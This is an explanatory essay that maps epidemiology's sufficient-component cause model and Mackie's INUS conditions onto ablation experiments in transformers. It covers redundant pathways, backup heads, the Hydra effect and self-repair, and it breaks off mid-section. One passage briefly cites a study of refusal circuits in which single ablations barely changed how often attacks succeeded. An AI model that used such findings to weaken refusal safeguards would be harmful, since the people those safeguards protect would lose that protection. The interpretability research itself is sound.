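# Sufficient-component causation and the attribution of model behaviour to internal parts

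## What is a sufficient-component cause, and what does an ablation test?

Epidemiologists use the sufficient-component cause model to describe how diseases with many causes arise. In this model, an outcome occurs whenever a complete set of conditions is in place, and several different sets may each be enough. The American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed it in 1976. The model is relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers commonly disable one internal part of a neural network to see how the output changes. Often the output changes little or not at all. Under Rothman's model, one possible reason is that a second complete set of parts produced the same output.

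### Rothman's causal pies

Flipping a switch turns on a light only if the bulb works, the wiring is good and there is power. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use this example to show that the everyday idea of the switch as the cause leaves out the other conditions the light needs. People credit the switch because it is usually the last thing to change, and they rarely think about the wiring until it fails because it was already in place.

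Rothman defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component cause, and the set is minimal because every one of them is needed. Rothman drew sufficient causes as pies and component causes as slices, and one disease can have several pies. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) includes a drawing, adapted from Rothman's original, in which five components labelled A to E fill three pies. A belongs to only two of the pies, so the outcome can occur without it. A component that appeared in every pie would be a necessary cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) gives the example of contaminated water, which is a necessary cause of cholera if every route to the disease runs through it, although drinking the water is not enough by itself to make someone ill.

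Few known causes of disease are necessary in this sense. For example, some people who never smoked get lung cancer, and some smokers never do. Removing such a cause can still prevent a great deal of disease, because a pie with a slice missing does not cause disease, even if the other slices are unknown.

Under the model, the shares of disease attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without drinking, it would fall to 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to about 142% because some cases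 need both exposures and count once for smoking and once for drinking.

Wensink and colleagues extend the same point to household lights, which need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully responsible for the light, so their shares add up to 500%, and there is no upper limit on the total. Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute of the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases, which left much less than 40% for work. The estimate may have been too high, but the critics' argument did not show this, because the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

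How strong a cause appears depends on the other causes present. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, calls it dietary. The mechanism is the same on both farms, but a different component varies on each, so an effect measured on one farm is a poor guide to the effect on the other.

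The sufficient-component cause model is taught in introductory courses, but VanderWeele and Robins noted in *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) that it had seen relatively little development or application. They set out to supply some of the missing formal theory.

### Mackie's house fire

The philosopher Mackie described much the same structure eleven years before Rothman, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). The paper begins with a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough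 for the fire, though other sets would have been enough too. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

Let A be the short-circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. ABC is one minimal sufficient condition, DEF and GHI might be others, and the fire occurs if and only if "ABC or DEF or GHI or ..." holds. Each three-letter group corresponds to one of Rothman's pies and each letter to a slice. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, state explicitly that a component of a sufficient cause is usually an INUS condition. It is not always one, because Mackie's definition requires that A is not sufficient alone and that another sufficient set exists. Mackie uses the looser phrase "at least an INUS condition" to cover causes that fail either requirement.

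For single events, Mackie adds that saying the short-circuit caused this particular fire normally implies that no other sufficient condition was present that day, so no stove had also tipped over. Such claims are harder to judge when two sufficient conditions are present, as in Mackie's example of a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at once. Neither bullet was necessary for his death, even in hindsight, although one or the other was. Mackie thinks ordinary speakers would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death, and leaves people free to decide how to use the word "cause" here.

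Epidemiologists have not quite settled this either. Rothman's 1976 definition, as Pearce and Vandenbroucke quote it, covers any act, event or state that "initiates or permits" a sequence ending in the effect, which seems to count both bullets as causes. But neither bullet meets Rothman and Greenland's 2005 definition of the cause of a disease event, which is a condition without which the event would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being fixed.

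### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

Between input and output, each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that the layers update in turn. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters that interpretability researchers still use constantly, the list has 768 entries. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. It reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result, so that (leaving out a rescaling step) one layer amounts to

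stream after attention = stream + attention output

stream after layer = stream after attention + MLP output

Several attention heads run in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head weights earlier positions by relevance and copies information from them to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) consists of many neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron has one row of weights that determines what it responds to and one column that determines what it adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*). GPT-2 small has 12 layers, with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each layer, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

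Because everything enters the stream by addition, one can split a logit into contributions after a run. Oskin multiplies each part's activation by how strongly its output column points toward the token in question. These products, plus the share that comes straight from the input embeddings, sum to the logit. The sum describes only the completed run, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of attribution. Later heads and neurons read what earlier ones wrote to the stream, so deleting one term can change many of the others.

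### Ablation and patching

Researchers intervene on a component to find out what the model would have done if that component had behaved differently. In zero ablation, they replace the component's output with zero and run the rest of the model as usual. The method is simple but easy to implement incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural-looking implementation that zeroes channels after the attention block has mixed its heads together, and so does not isolate any head. Zero may also be a value the component never takes. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled unless zero is the component's resting state.

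Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a sample of text. This removes what is specific to the present input while keeping what the component contributes on every input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a well-known use of it in a study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, where the researchers mean-ablated everything outside their proposed circuit. But the average can be as unnatural as zero. If two neurons' joint activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, a combination the neurons never produce.

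In resampling ablation, the replacement value comes from another input, drawn at random. It is therefore a value the component actually takes, though on a different text. The value may carry misleading information from that text, so a researcher repeats the draw and averages the results.

Patching is a more targeted method related to ablation, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. Mueller's example uses "The manager", which calls for "is", as the clean input and "The managers", which calls for "are", as the corrupted input. Noising means running the model on the clean input and inserting an activation from the corrupted one, to see whether the model loses its preference for "is". Denoising means running the model on the corrupted input and inserting an activation from the clean one, to see whether that preference returns.

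Researchers often describe these experiments in logical terms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives ablation as the test of necessity, and patching from a clean run into a corrupted one (denoising) as the test of sufficiency. But its definition of sufficiency is stricter than that test, because it requires the behaviour to occur when *only* the component is active. In a denoising run, nearly all the other heads and neurons are active too, and the behaviour can depend on them even though they are processing the wrong input. Similarly, if the house with the light has good wiring, power and a bulb, flipping the switch turns on the light every time. The switch would count as sufficient under the denoising test, although Rothman counts it as one component among several.

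*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related complaint about how researchers describe such results. If patching a set of components shifts the output, the set is enough to shift the output. Researchers then often call the set *the* mechanism, and so also claim that nothing else could have produced the effect and that the behaviour would have failed without the set.

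Ablating groups can lead to a similar mistake. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) ranked attention heads by their patching effect and ablated them cumulatively from the top. The probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero, whereas in the control condition it reached zero only after nearly all the heads were ablated. The paper concluded that the heads were both sufficient and necessary. The result is good evidence for this claim about the heads as a group, but it doesn't follow that any single head was necessary. In Mackie's story, the man would have lived without both bullets, but not if only one had been removed.

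### What an unchanged output leaves open

Ablating a component sometimes leaves the output unchanged. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports an example from a transformer for gene-expression data. Flattening the attention patterns of the five top-ranked heads left the model's score at 0.704, flattening ten left it at 0.703, and deleting the MLP output of one late layer, or of three, left it at 0.704. The paper interprets this as redundancy spread across the network. These parts could also do nothing for this task, and the unchanged scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

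Epidemiologists face another form of this difficulty. Pearce and Vandenbroucke quote Tyler VanderWeele's distinction between studying the effects of causes and studying the causes of effects. The first can be done by comparing what happens with and without an exposure, while the second starts from the outcome and considers everything that might have brought it about. An ablation studies the effects of causes, since it shows whether the output would differ without a given part. Rothman's model addresses the causes of effects by describing which sets of parts could have produced the output.

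Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, supplies algebra that shows how much falls between the two. Let E be an exposure that a person either has or lacks. Sufficient causes then come in three types: C₁, which operates regardless of E; C₂ together with E; and C₃ together with the absence of E. Each C stands for all the background conditions that the pie needs, and equals 1 if they are present and 0 if not. So

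outcome with E = max(C₁, C₂)

outcome without E = max(C₁, C₃)

There are eight possible backgrounds but only four pairs of outcomes. Epidemiologists call a person "doomed" if the outcome occurs either way, and five backgrounds give that result: the four with C₁ = 1, and the one with C₁ = 0 and both C₂ and C₃ equal to 1. Each of the other three pairs results from exactly one background.

Suzuki writes about patients, but the algebra also applies to models if E means "this head is intact" and the outcome is that the model produces the expected token. An ablation that changes nothing is then the doomed case, and it is the least informative result because several backgrounds fit it. If only C₁ is present, the head plays no part. If C₁ and C₂ are present, the head completes one sufficient set, but another is complete without it. If C₂ and C₃ are present, the head's set produces the token, and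 removing the head completes a different set that also produces it. An ablation that destroys the behaviour fits only one background, C₂ alone.

The percentages in the smoking example can miss cases in the same way. If neither habit ever prevents cancer, the four rates allow for up to 2 of the 12 cases to be people for whom either habit alone would have been enough, and neither the 75% nor the 67% includes them.

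Recovering the sets takes a different experiment, in which one keeps a few components and ablates all the others. The network counterpart of a pie is a minimal sufficient set, a group of components that preserves the behaviour when all others are ablated, but only if every member of the group is kept. Oskin ran both kinds of experiment on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, counting neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. Removing thirteen components changed a prediction. Keeping eight and zeroing the rest at that position preserved it, while keeping eight random components never worked in tests on 115 predictions. A small sufficient set therefore exists, but there may be others.

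Even a full list of sufficient sets might not identify the mechanisms at work. VanderWeele and Robins point out that different collections of minimal sufficient causes can account equally well for the same outcomes, and that the real mechanisms need not be minimal. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes from a similar ambiguity that Rothman's model is more useful for thinking than for inference. That seems right for medicine, where we can't observe the same patient both exposed and unexposed. Networks are much better suited to inference because one can run the same prompt a thousand times, removing a different combination of parts each time.

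Interpretability researchers have nonetheless made little use of the connection. The closest published link to epidemiology is *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a paper on explaining individual predictions, which cites Mackie and VanderWeele's work on sufficient-component causes. Work on the internal parts of networks draws on philosophy instead. Mueller, who argues that ablations miss redundant causes, cites Mackie once in passing, and Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* proposes an INUS test for circuits that nobody has yet implemented. Neither mentions Rothman, and no interpretability paper appears to apply Rothman's model by name.

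## Why can removing one part of a network change nothing?

If leaving more of a network intact never removes the behaviour, a short calculation shows which ablations must have no effect. In *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, VanderWeele and Richardson (2012) write Rothman's model in the notation engineers use for digital circuits, where a pie is an AND of its slices and the outcome is an OR of the pies. The same algebra fits network components that are either intact or ablated.

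### The algebra of ablation

A researcher first has to fix one prompt, one behaviour that is either present or absent (say, "Paris" has the highest logit), and the value that will replace the output of any ablated component. For any group S of components, let

f(S) = 1 if the behaviour survives when only the components in S are intact

f(S) = 0 if it does not

The full model shows the behaviour, and the model with every component ablated does not. Assume for now that the function f is monotone, meaning that restoring a component never destroys the behaviour.

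Then f(S) = 1 exactly when S contains a minimal sufficient set. If S contains one, the other members of S don't stop the behaviour, so f(S) = 1. Conversely, if f(S) = 1, we can remove the members of S one at a time, putting back any whose removal stops the behaviour. The remaining group produces the behaviour on its own, but wouldn't if any member were removed, so it is a minimal sufficient set inside S. So f is an OR over the minimal sufficient sets, each of which is an AND over its members.

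Ablating a single component c leaves everything else intact, so the behaviour survives exactly when some minimal sufficient set excludes c. A single ablation therefore detects only necessary components, meaning those in every minimal sufficient set. A component could belong to nine out of ten minimal sufficient sets and still show no effect when ablated.

The same argument applies to a group K. Ablating K ends the behaviour exactly when K includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, because otherwise some set remains intact. The minimal groups that meet this condition are the cut sets. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a closely related result for circuits. They call a group a "blocking set" if ablating it breaks every circuit. Under a monotone test of faithfulness, the smallest group that shares a component with every circuit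 is the smallest blocking set, and the smallest group that shares a component with every blocking set is the smallest circuit. They use this result to search for small circuits in image classifiers, first listing the blocking sets of up to three components.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the simplest case, in which either of two components A and B is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising only one of them does nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this, showing that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. Trained models seem to contain such alternatives. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found several equivalent computation paths for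 the same fact, though it is unclear whether models use all of them when nobody intervenes.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with people who complete two pies. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes etiologic cases, where the exposure was part of the pie that made the person ill, from excess cases, where the person would also have stayed well to the end of the study without the exposure. Comparing outcomes with and without the exposure captures only the excess cases, so a true cause can appear to have no effect. This is more common when pies overlap, because fewer conditions have to coincide. If 40% of people have each background condition, 6.4% of exposed people complete two pies with no shared slice, but 16% complete two pies that share one.

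### A network with six components

Take components A to F, and suppose the minimal sufficient sets are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}. The behaviour occurs when

(A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E)

If a researcher ablates A, D and E still produce the behaviour. If the researcher ablates B or C, the other still produces it together with A. Ablating D or E leaves both of A's sets intact, and F belongs to no set. All six single ablations therefore leave the behaviour unchanged, even though only F is irrelevant, so the results do not distinguish F from A. Denoising one component at a time would not distinguish them either if the six work in parallel, because no single component is sufficient.

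Ablating pairs helps a little, but only two of the 15 pairs, {A,D} and {A,E}, end the behaviour. Both fit the philosopher David Lewis's definition of redundant causes, which Gatto and Campbell quote: the effect would still have occurred without either one, but not without both. Ablating pairs doesn't reveal that B and C matter, because losing either one makes a difference only if the other is gone along with D or E. Detecting their role takes the triples {B,C,D} and {B,C,E}. These two triples and the two pairs are all the cut sets. Seven other triples also end the behaviour, but each is just {A,D} or {A,E} plus a part that didn't need to be removed.

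Every member of a minimal sufficient set belongs to some cut set. For example, suppose B belongs to the minimal sufficient set {A,B}. Ablating everything except A ends the behaviour. We can then restore the ablated components one at a time, keeping each one restored only if the behaviour stays lost. B must stay ablated, because restoring it would complete {A,B}. The components still ablated at the end form a cut set that contains B. A component is therefore irrelevant exactly when it belongs to no cut set.

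Finding the cut sets takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and more than 10⁴³ groups in all. Researchers sometimes try pairs. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), ablated heads jointly and describes three of them as mutually substitutable backups. If each of the three were enough by itself, the behaviour would survive the removal of any two and end only when all three were removed.

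The example also tests the method that Mechanistic Validity's INUS page proposes, which is to find all the minimal sufficient sets, count how many contain each component, and use that count to determine the component's role. The method labels the six components as follows.

| Component | Sufficient sets containing it | Effect of ablating it alone | Size of smallest cut set containing it | Label under Mechanistic Validity's scheme |
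|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | none | 2 | true INUS condition |
| B | 1 of 3 | none | 3 | fragile |
| C | 1 of 3 | none | 3 | fragile |
| D | 1 of 3 | none | 2 | fragile |
| E | 1 of 3 | none | 2 | fragile |
| F | 0 of 3 | none | in no cut set | no label |

The page labels four components "fragile", meaning that they have no backup circuit, and calls such components "critical failure points". Yet removing any one of the four changes nothing. The page also contradicts an earlier passage, which calls components in only one set "more replaceable", a better description of B.

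The underlying mistake is to count the sets that contain a component, because the behaviour survives a component's loss only if some sufficient set doesn't include it. The page's prediction that components in many sets are "harder to kill" fails for a component that belongs to every set, since losing it always stops the behaviour. "Fragile" is right only if the network has a single minimal sufficient set, in which case the component is in every set and the page's separate label for necessary components already applies. The size of the smallest cut set containing a component would be a better guide, and it ranks B and C, which can each stand in for the other, behind A, D and E.

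Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments* lists INUS among 13 causal instruments and defines an instrument as "a concrete, runnable test". But as of May 2026 there was no script for the INUS test, so nobody appears to have relied on these labels yet.

### When restoring a component does harm

All of this depends on f being monotone, and Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network in which f is not. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Its output is the XOR of the nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node 1 carries x₂, nodes 2 and 3 each carry x₁, nodes 4 and 5 each carry the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and node 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

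Node 1 alone gives the right output on every input, but setting node 2 to zero breaks the network because nothing then cancels node 3's copy of x₁. If the network were monotonic, the theorem would imply that ablating node 2 does nothing, because the sufficient set {node 1} excludes it. Node 2 is needed only when node 3 is present, so without monotonicity, an ablation that destroys the behaviour doesn't show that the component was necessary.

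The toy example also shows how the keep-only experiment differs from Rothman's model. In VanderWeele and Richardson's formal definition, a sufficient cause brings about the outcome whatever the state of the other conditions. Keeping a group and ablating the rest tests only the state in which everything else is missing. Node 1 passes that test but doesn't meet the definition, because restoring node 2 alone spoils the output. If f is monotone, the two standards agree.

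Monotonicity also removes the ambiguity about which sets to list. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example with three causes in which X₃ alone produces the outcome, but X₂ and X₃ together do not unless X₁ is also present. Two lists of sufficient causes then fit all eight combinations. One pairs X₁ with X₂ and the other pairs X₁ with X₃. No experiment on the three causes could distinguish the two lists. A monotone f has only one list. When only the members of one minimal sufficient set are intact, no other minimal set is complete, so a list without that set would fail to account for the outcome.

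Language models contain components that work against the answer. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts attention heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones by their effect on task performance. Oskin found that, across eighteen models, contributions away from the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution toward it, though Oskin attributes most of this to routine upkeep of the residual stream. Opposing contributions don't necessarily make f non-monotone, because restoring an interfering head lowers the right answer's margin but changes the yes-or-no result only if that margin was already small.

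Stricter conditions on circuits can guarantee monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues count a circuit as faithful only if it matches the model for every input in a continuous range and for every value the other components can take over a range at least as wide. They also require that any two partial patterns of activation can be combined into one that is still allowed. Adding a component then only fixes values that were previously free to vary, so it can't break the circuit. But certifying a circuit against all these replacement values took about twelve minutes on a small network for handwritten digits, compared with a fraction of a second for an ordinary search, and current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art language models. For those models, the practical option is to look for violations by restoring components to groups that already work and checking whether the behaviour is ever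 lost. A single violation refutes monotonicity, but finding none in a sample only weakly supports it.

### Other explanations of a null result

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examines how language models refuse harmful requests. In every model tested, removing any single component from the candidate circuit made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which is a reasonable interpretation, but such small effects can have several other causes.

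The most mundane explanation is that the ablation was faulty. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared a method that actually removes a head with one that zeroes channels after the heads' outputs have been mixed. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

**Irrelevance.** The component may do nothing for this behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (F. Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measurement of a single component in the intact model can always rule this out. Gong and colleagues construct a dormant backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. The two differ only after the main components are gone, so the test is to remove those first and then ablate the candidate again.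 They ran this test in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They removed three heads known to supply the name and ranked the others by how much their ablation effects grew. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking used ordinary single ablations. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, which is worse than chance, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

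A null result on this test shows only that a component makes no difference when those particular heads are removed. In the six-component network, B still looks irrelevant after a researcher removes D. It also looks irrelevant after the researcher removes both A and D, because the behaviour is already gone. B makes a difference in 6 of the 32 possible states of the other five components, and F makes a difference in none. Proving that a component is always irrelevant requires checking all 32 states.

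Removing a component can change nothing if the replacement value is close to the original. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but a component that represents only that the answer should be a country has about the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing. Researchers can address this by measuring how far the replacement moved the activation, and by repeating the experiment with prompts that differ more or with another kind of ablation.

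The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post about one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, reports that zeroing a head cut one feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. A head that writes roughly the same thing on every input would produce this kind of disagreement. Each number is the head's effect relative to a particular replacement. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* makes the same point about drug trials, where comparing a drug with a placebo and comparing it with an older drug measure different effects. The problem also affects circuits. When Hadad and colleagues took circuits found with zero or mean replacement and checked them over a continuous range of replacement values, only 33% to 63% held up, depending on the dataset and method.

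**The metric may not detect the change.** In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where a head can lose much of its influence without changing any answer. The log-probability of the correct token still changed in both cases, so it is the better measure of whether an ablation had an effect.

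A graded measure can also show that an ablation left the answer unchanged because the margin was large enough, not because a separate pathway took over. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images that conflict with what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads flipped some answers, and for 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone was not enough. Individual ablations still lowered the relevant margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If, for illustration, any 15 of the 21 heads could keep the answer in place, there would be 54,264 minimal sufficient sets, all drawn from one pool of heads with some to spare. Redundancy in the Boolean sense therefore doesn't require a separate backup system.

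Removing a head may change little because its effects cancel. The head may raise the answer's score directly while also feeding a later head that lowers it. Ablating the earlier head removes both effects, so the score hardly changes. Path patching can measure the two routes separately because it replaces the activation for only one chosen recipient. Averages can also hide cancellation if an ablation helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half, so the results are worth checking prompt by prompt.

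Removing a component may change nothing because of **self-repair**, in which the remaining components change what they do once it is gone. The function f records only whether the behaviour survives, so it has the same values whether a second pathway was running all along or started up after the ablation. To separate these cases, a researcher can ablate the component while holding the other heads at the outputs they had in the intact run. If an effect now appears, the other heads' reaction was hiding it. A result of no effect is harder to interpret, because the freeze also blocks any influence the component normally has through those heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the backups that their method had identified, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

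## Are null effects due to spare pathways or to the network's reaction?

A model can still give the right answer after an ablation for different reasons. Suppose an attention head P supplies the answer, and a later head K can supply it too. K may already have been supplying it alongside P, in which case its contribution remains when P is removed, or K may start supplying it only after the removal. The answer can also persist without a second head, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length just before computing the logits. If removing P shortens the stream, this division scales up whatever support for the answer remains.

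### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so this is a case of overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first instead, it is a case of preemption: Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. In both cases the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw, so removing her throw can't show which case occurred.

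The same is true of heads. Under overdetermination, the model gives the right answer when

P or K

Under preemption, K fires only when P is absent, so the model gives the right answer when

P or (not-P and K)

The two formulas have the same truth table:

| Heads left intact | Right answer? | Is K active under overdetermination? | Is K active under preemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and K | yes | yes | no |
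| P only | yes | K removed | K removed |
| K only | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | K removed | K removed |

An experiment that records only whether the answer survives fills in the second column, which is the function f of the previous section. Both mechanisms have the same f, so further ablations scored this way cannot tell them apart. The mechanisms differ in the top row, which a researcher can see by recording K's output in the intact run and again after removing P.

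The freezing test from the previous section removes P while holding K at its output from the intact network. This shows whether the answer depends on K's reaction. But the answer might be lost in this test even if K was active all along, because K's ordinary contribution may have been too weak to produce it without P.

Rothman's model can represent preemption because the absence of a factor can itself be a component cause. One pie contains P, and the other contains K and the absence of P. In Suzuki's notation, with P as the exposure, preemption is the background with C₂ and C₃, and overdetermination is the background with C₁ and C₂. But the second pie isn't minimal. When K is intact, the answer appears with or without P, so K alone is sufficient. Reducing the list to minimal sets therefore deletes the absence of P, the one condition that distinguished preemption from overdetermination. VanderWeele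 and Robins's warning that real mechanisms need not be minimal applies here.

Epidemiologists distinguish preemption from overdetermination by timing. A person falls ill when the first causal pie, or sufficient set of causes, is complete. If another pie would have been completed a year later, the first preempts it, so an exposure in the first pie can be an etiologic cause of an illness that would have occurred anyway. If two pies are completed at the same moment, they overdetermine the illness.

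The layers of a transformer also run in order, but whereas illness ends the race between pies, the model keeps running after a head writes the right name to the stream. K can still add the same name before the model computes its logits, so something that depends on P has to suppress K to prevent this. Preemption in a transformer therefore requires a causal link from P to K, which researchers can look for.

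Mueller adds that under preemption, ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup restores less than the whole effect. If the backup restores the whole effect, ablating the first cause changes nothing, so ablation misses both.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case came from the name-completion task mentioned earlier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and later break off at "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Three attention heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

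The circuit had several copies of most kinds of head. To check for copies they had missed, the researchers knocked out all three name movers together by mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They then searched the damaged network for heads that now affected the logits directly, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly followed the repeated name.

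Gong and colleagues repeated the removal on their own prompts and measured a fall of 0.28 logits from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the backups and the name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. On its own, this result fits both formulas. They also saw a sharp fall when they froze the backups, which is more informative because freezing would have made no difference if the backups had always supplied the name at full strength. Much of what survives the removal therefore depends on the backups' reaction.

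Mueller classes these heads as a case of preemption, but the recordings by Wang and colleagues suggest that this is too simple. The heads that became the main contributors after the knockout were already raising the right name's score slightly before it. The researchers also found two "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. After the knockout these lowered the right name's score less, and one of them began to raise it. The 5% figure is therefore the net result of some heads raising the score more and others lowering it less.

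The label "backup" describes only what these heads do on one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated. When given the version of the residual stream that the name movers receive, the backup heads also started moving names. Both groups seem to respond to the same cue, which the name movers act on first and may then cancel.

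Rushing and Nanda fit this into a broader hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a draft answer held in the residual stream. A later head would then do a job only if earlier layers hadn't already done it, so backups would arise even in a model that was never trained with parts missing. But they also list evidence that this isn't a general account. For example, models don't seem to compensate for the removal of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

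Wang and colleagues had instead guessed that the origin was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Dropout could plausibly train a model to keep working when a head is removed.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout may have contributed to this behaviour in GPT-2 small, but it isn't required. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout.

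They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated, here by resampling its output from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also damages whatever depends on it.

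To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their example runs, removing an important attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

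The paper also reports that compensation explained 92% of the variance in later layers' responses when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it made up. Almost all of the response at that layer came from a weakening of the MLPs' opposing effect, so it is poor evidence that other parts had taken over the ablated layer's function.

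McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally equals u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u otherwise, so y is always u. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases. Self-repair is a case of preemption, because a backup source takes over when x is removed. Under erasure nothing takes over, because x never had a net effect on y. The null ablation result is then correct about x, and the large direct effect is misleading.

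In real models, erasure is partial. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a component adds some amount to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 70% of that amount. Removing the first component therefore lowers the logit by only 30% of the amount, although the model had no spare source for the other 70%.

### Rescaling

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text, using several families of models and ablating one attention head at a time. For Pythia-1B, an open research model, they used a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as

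self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

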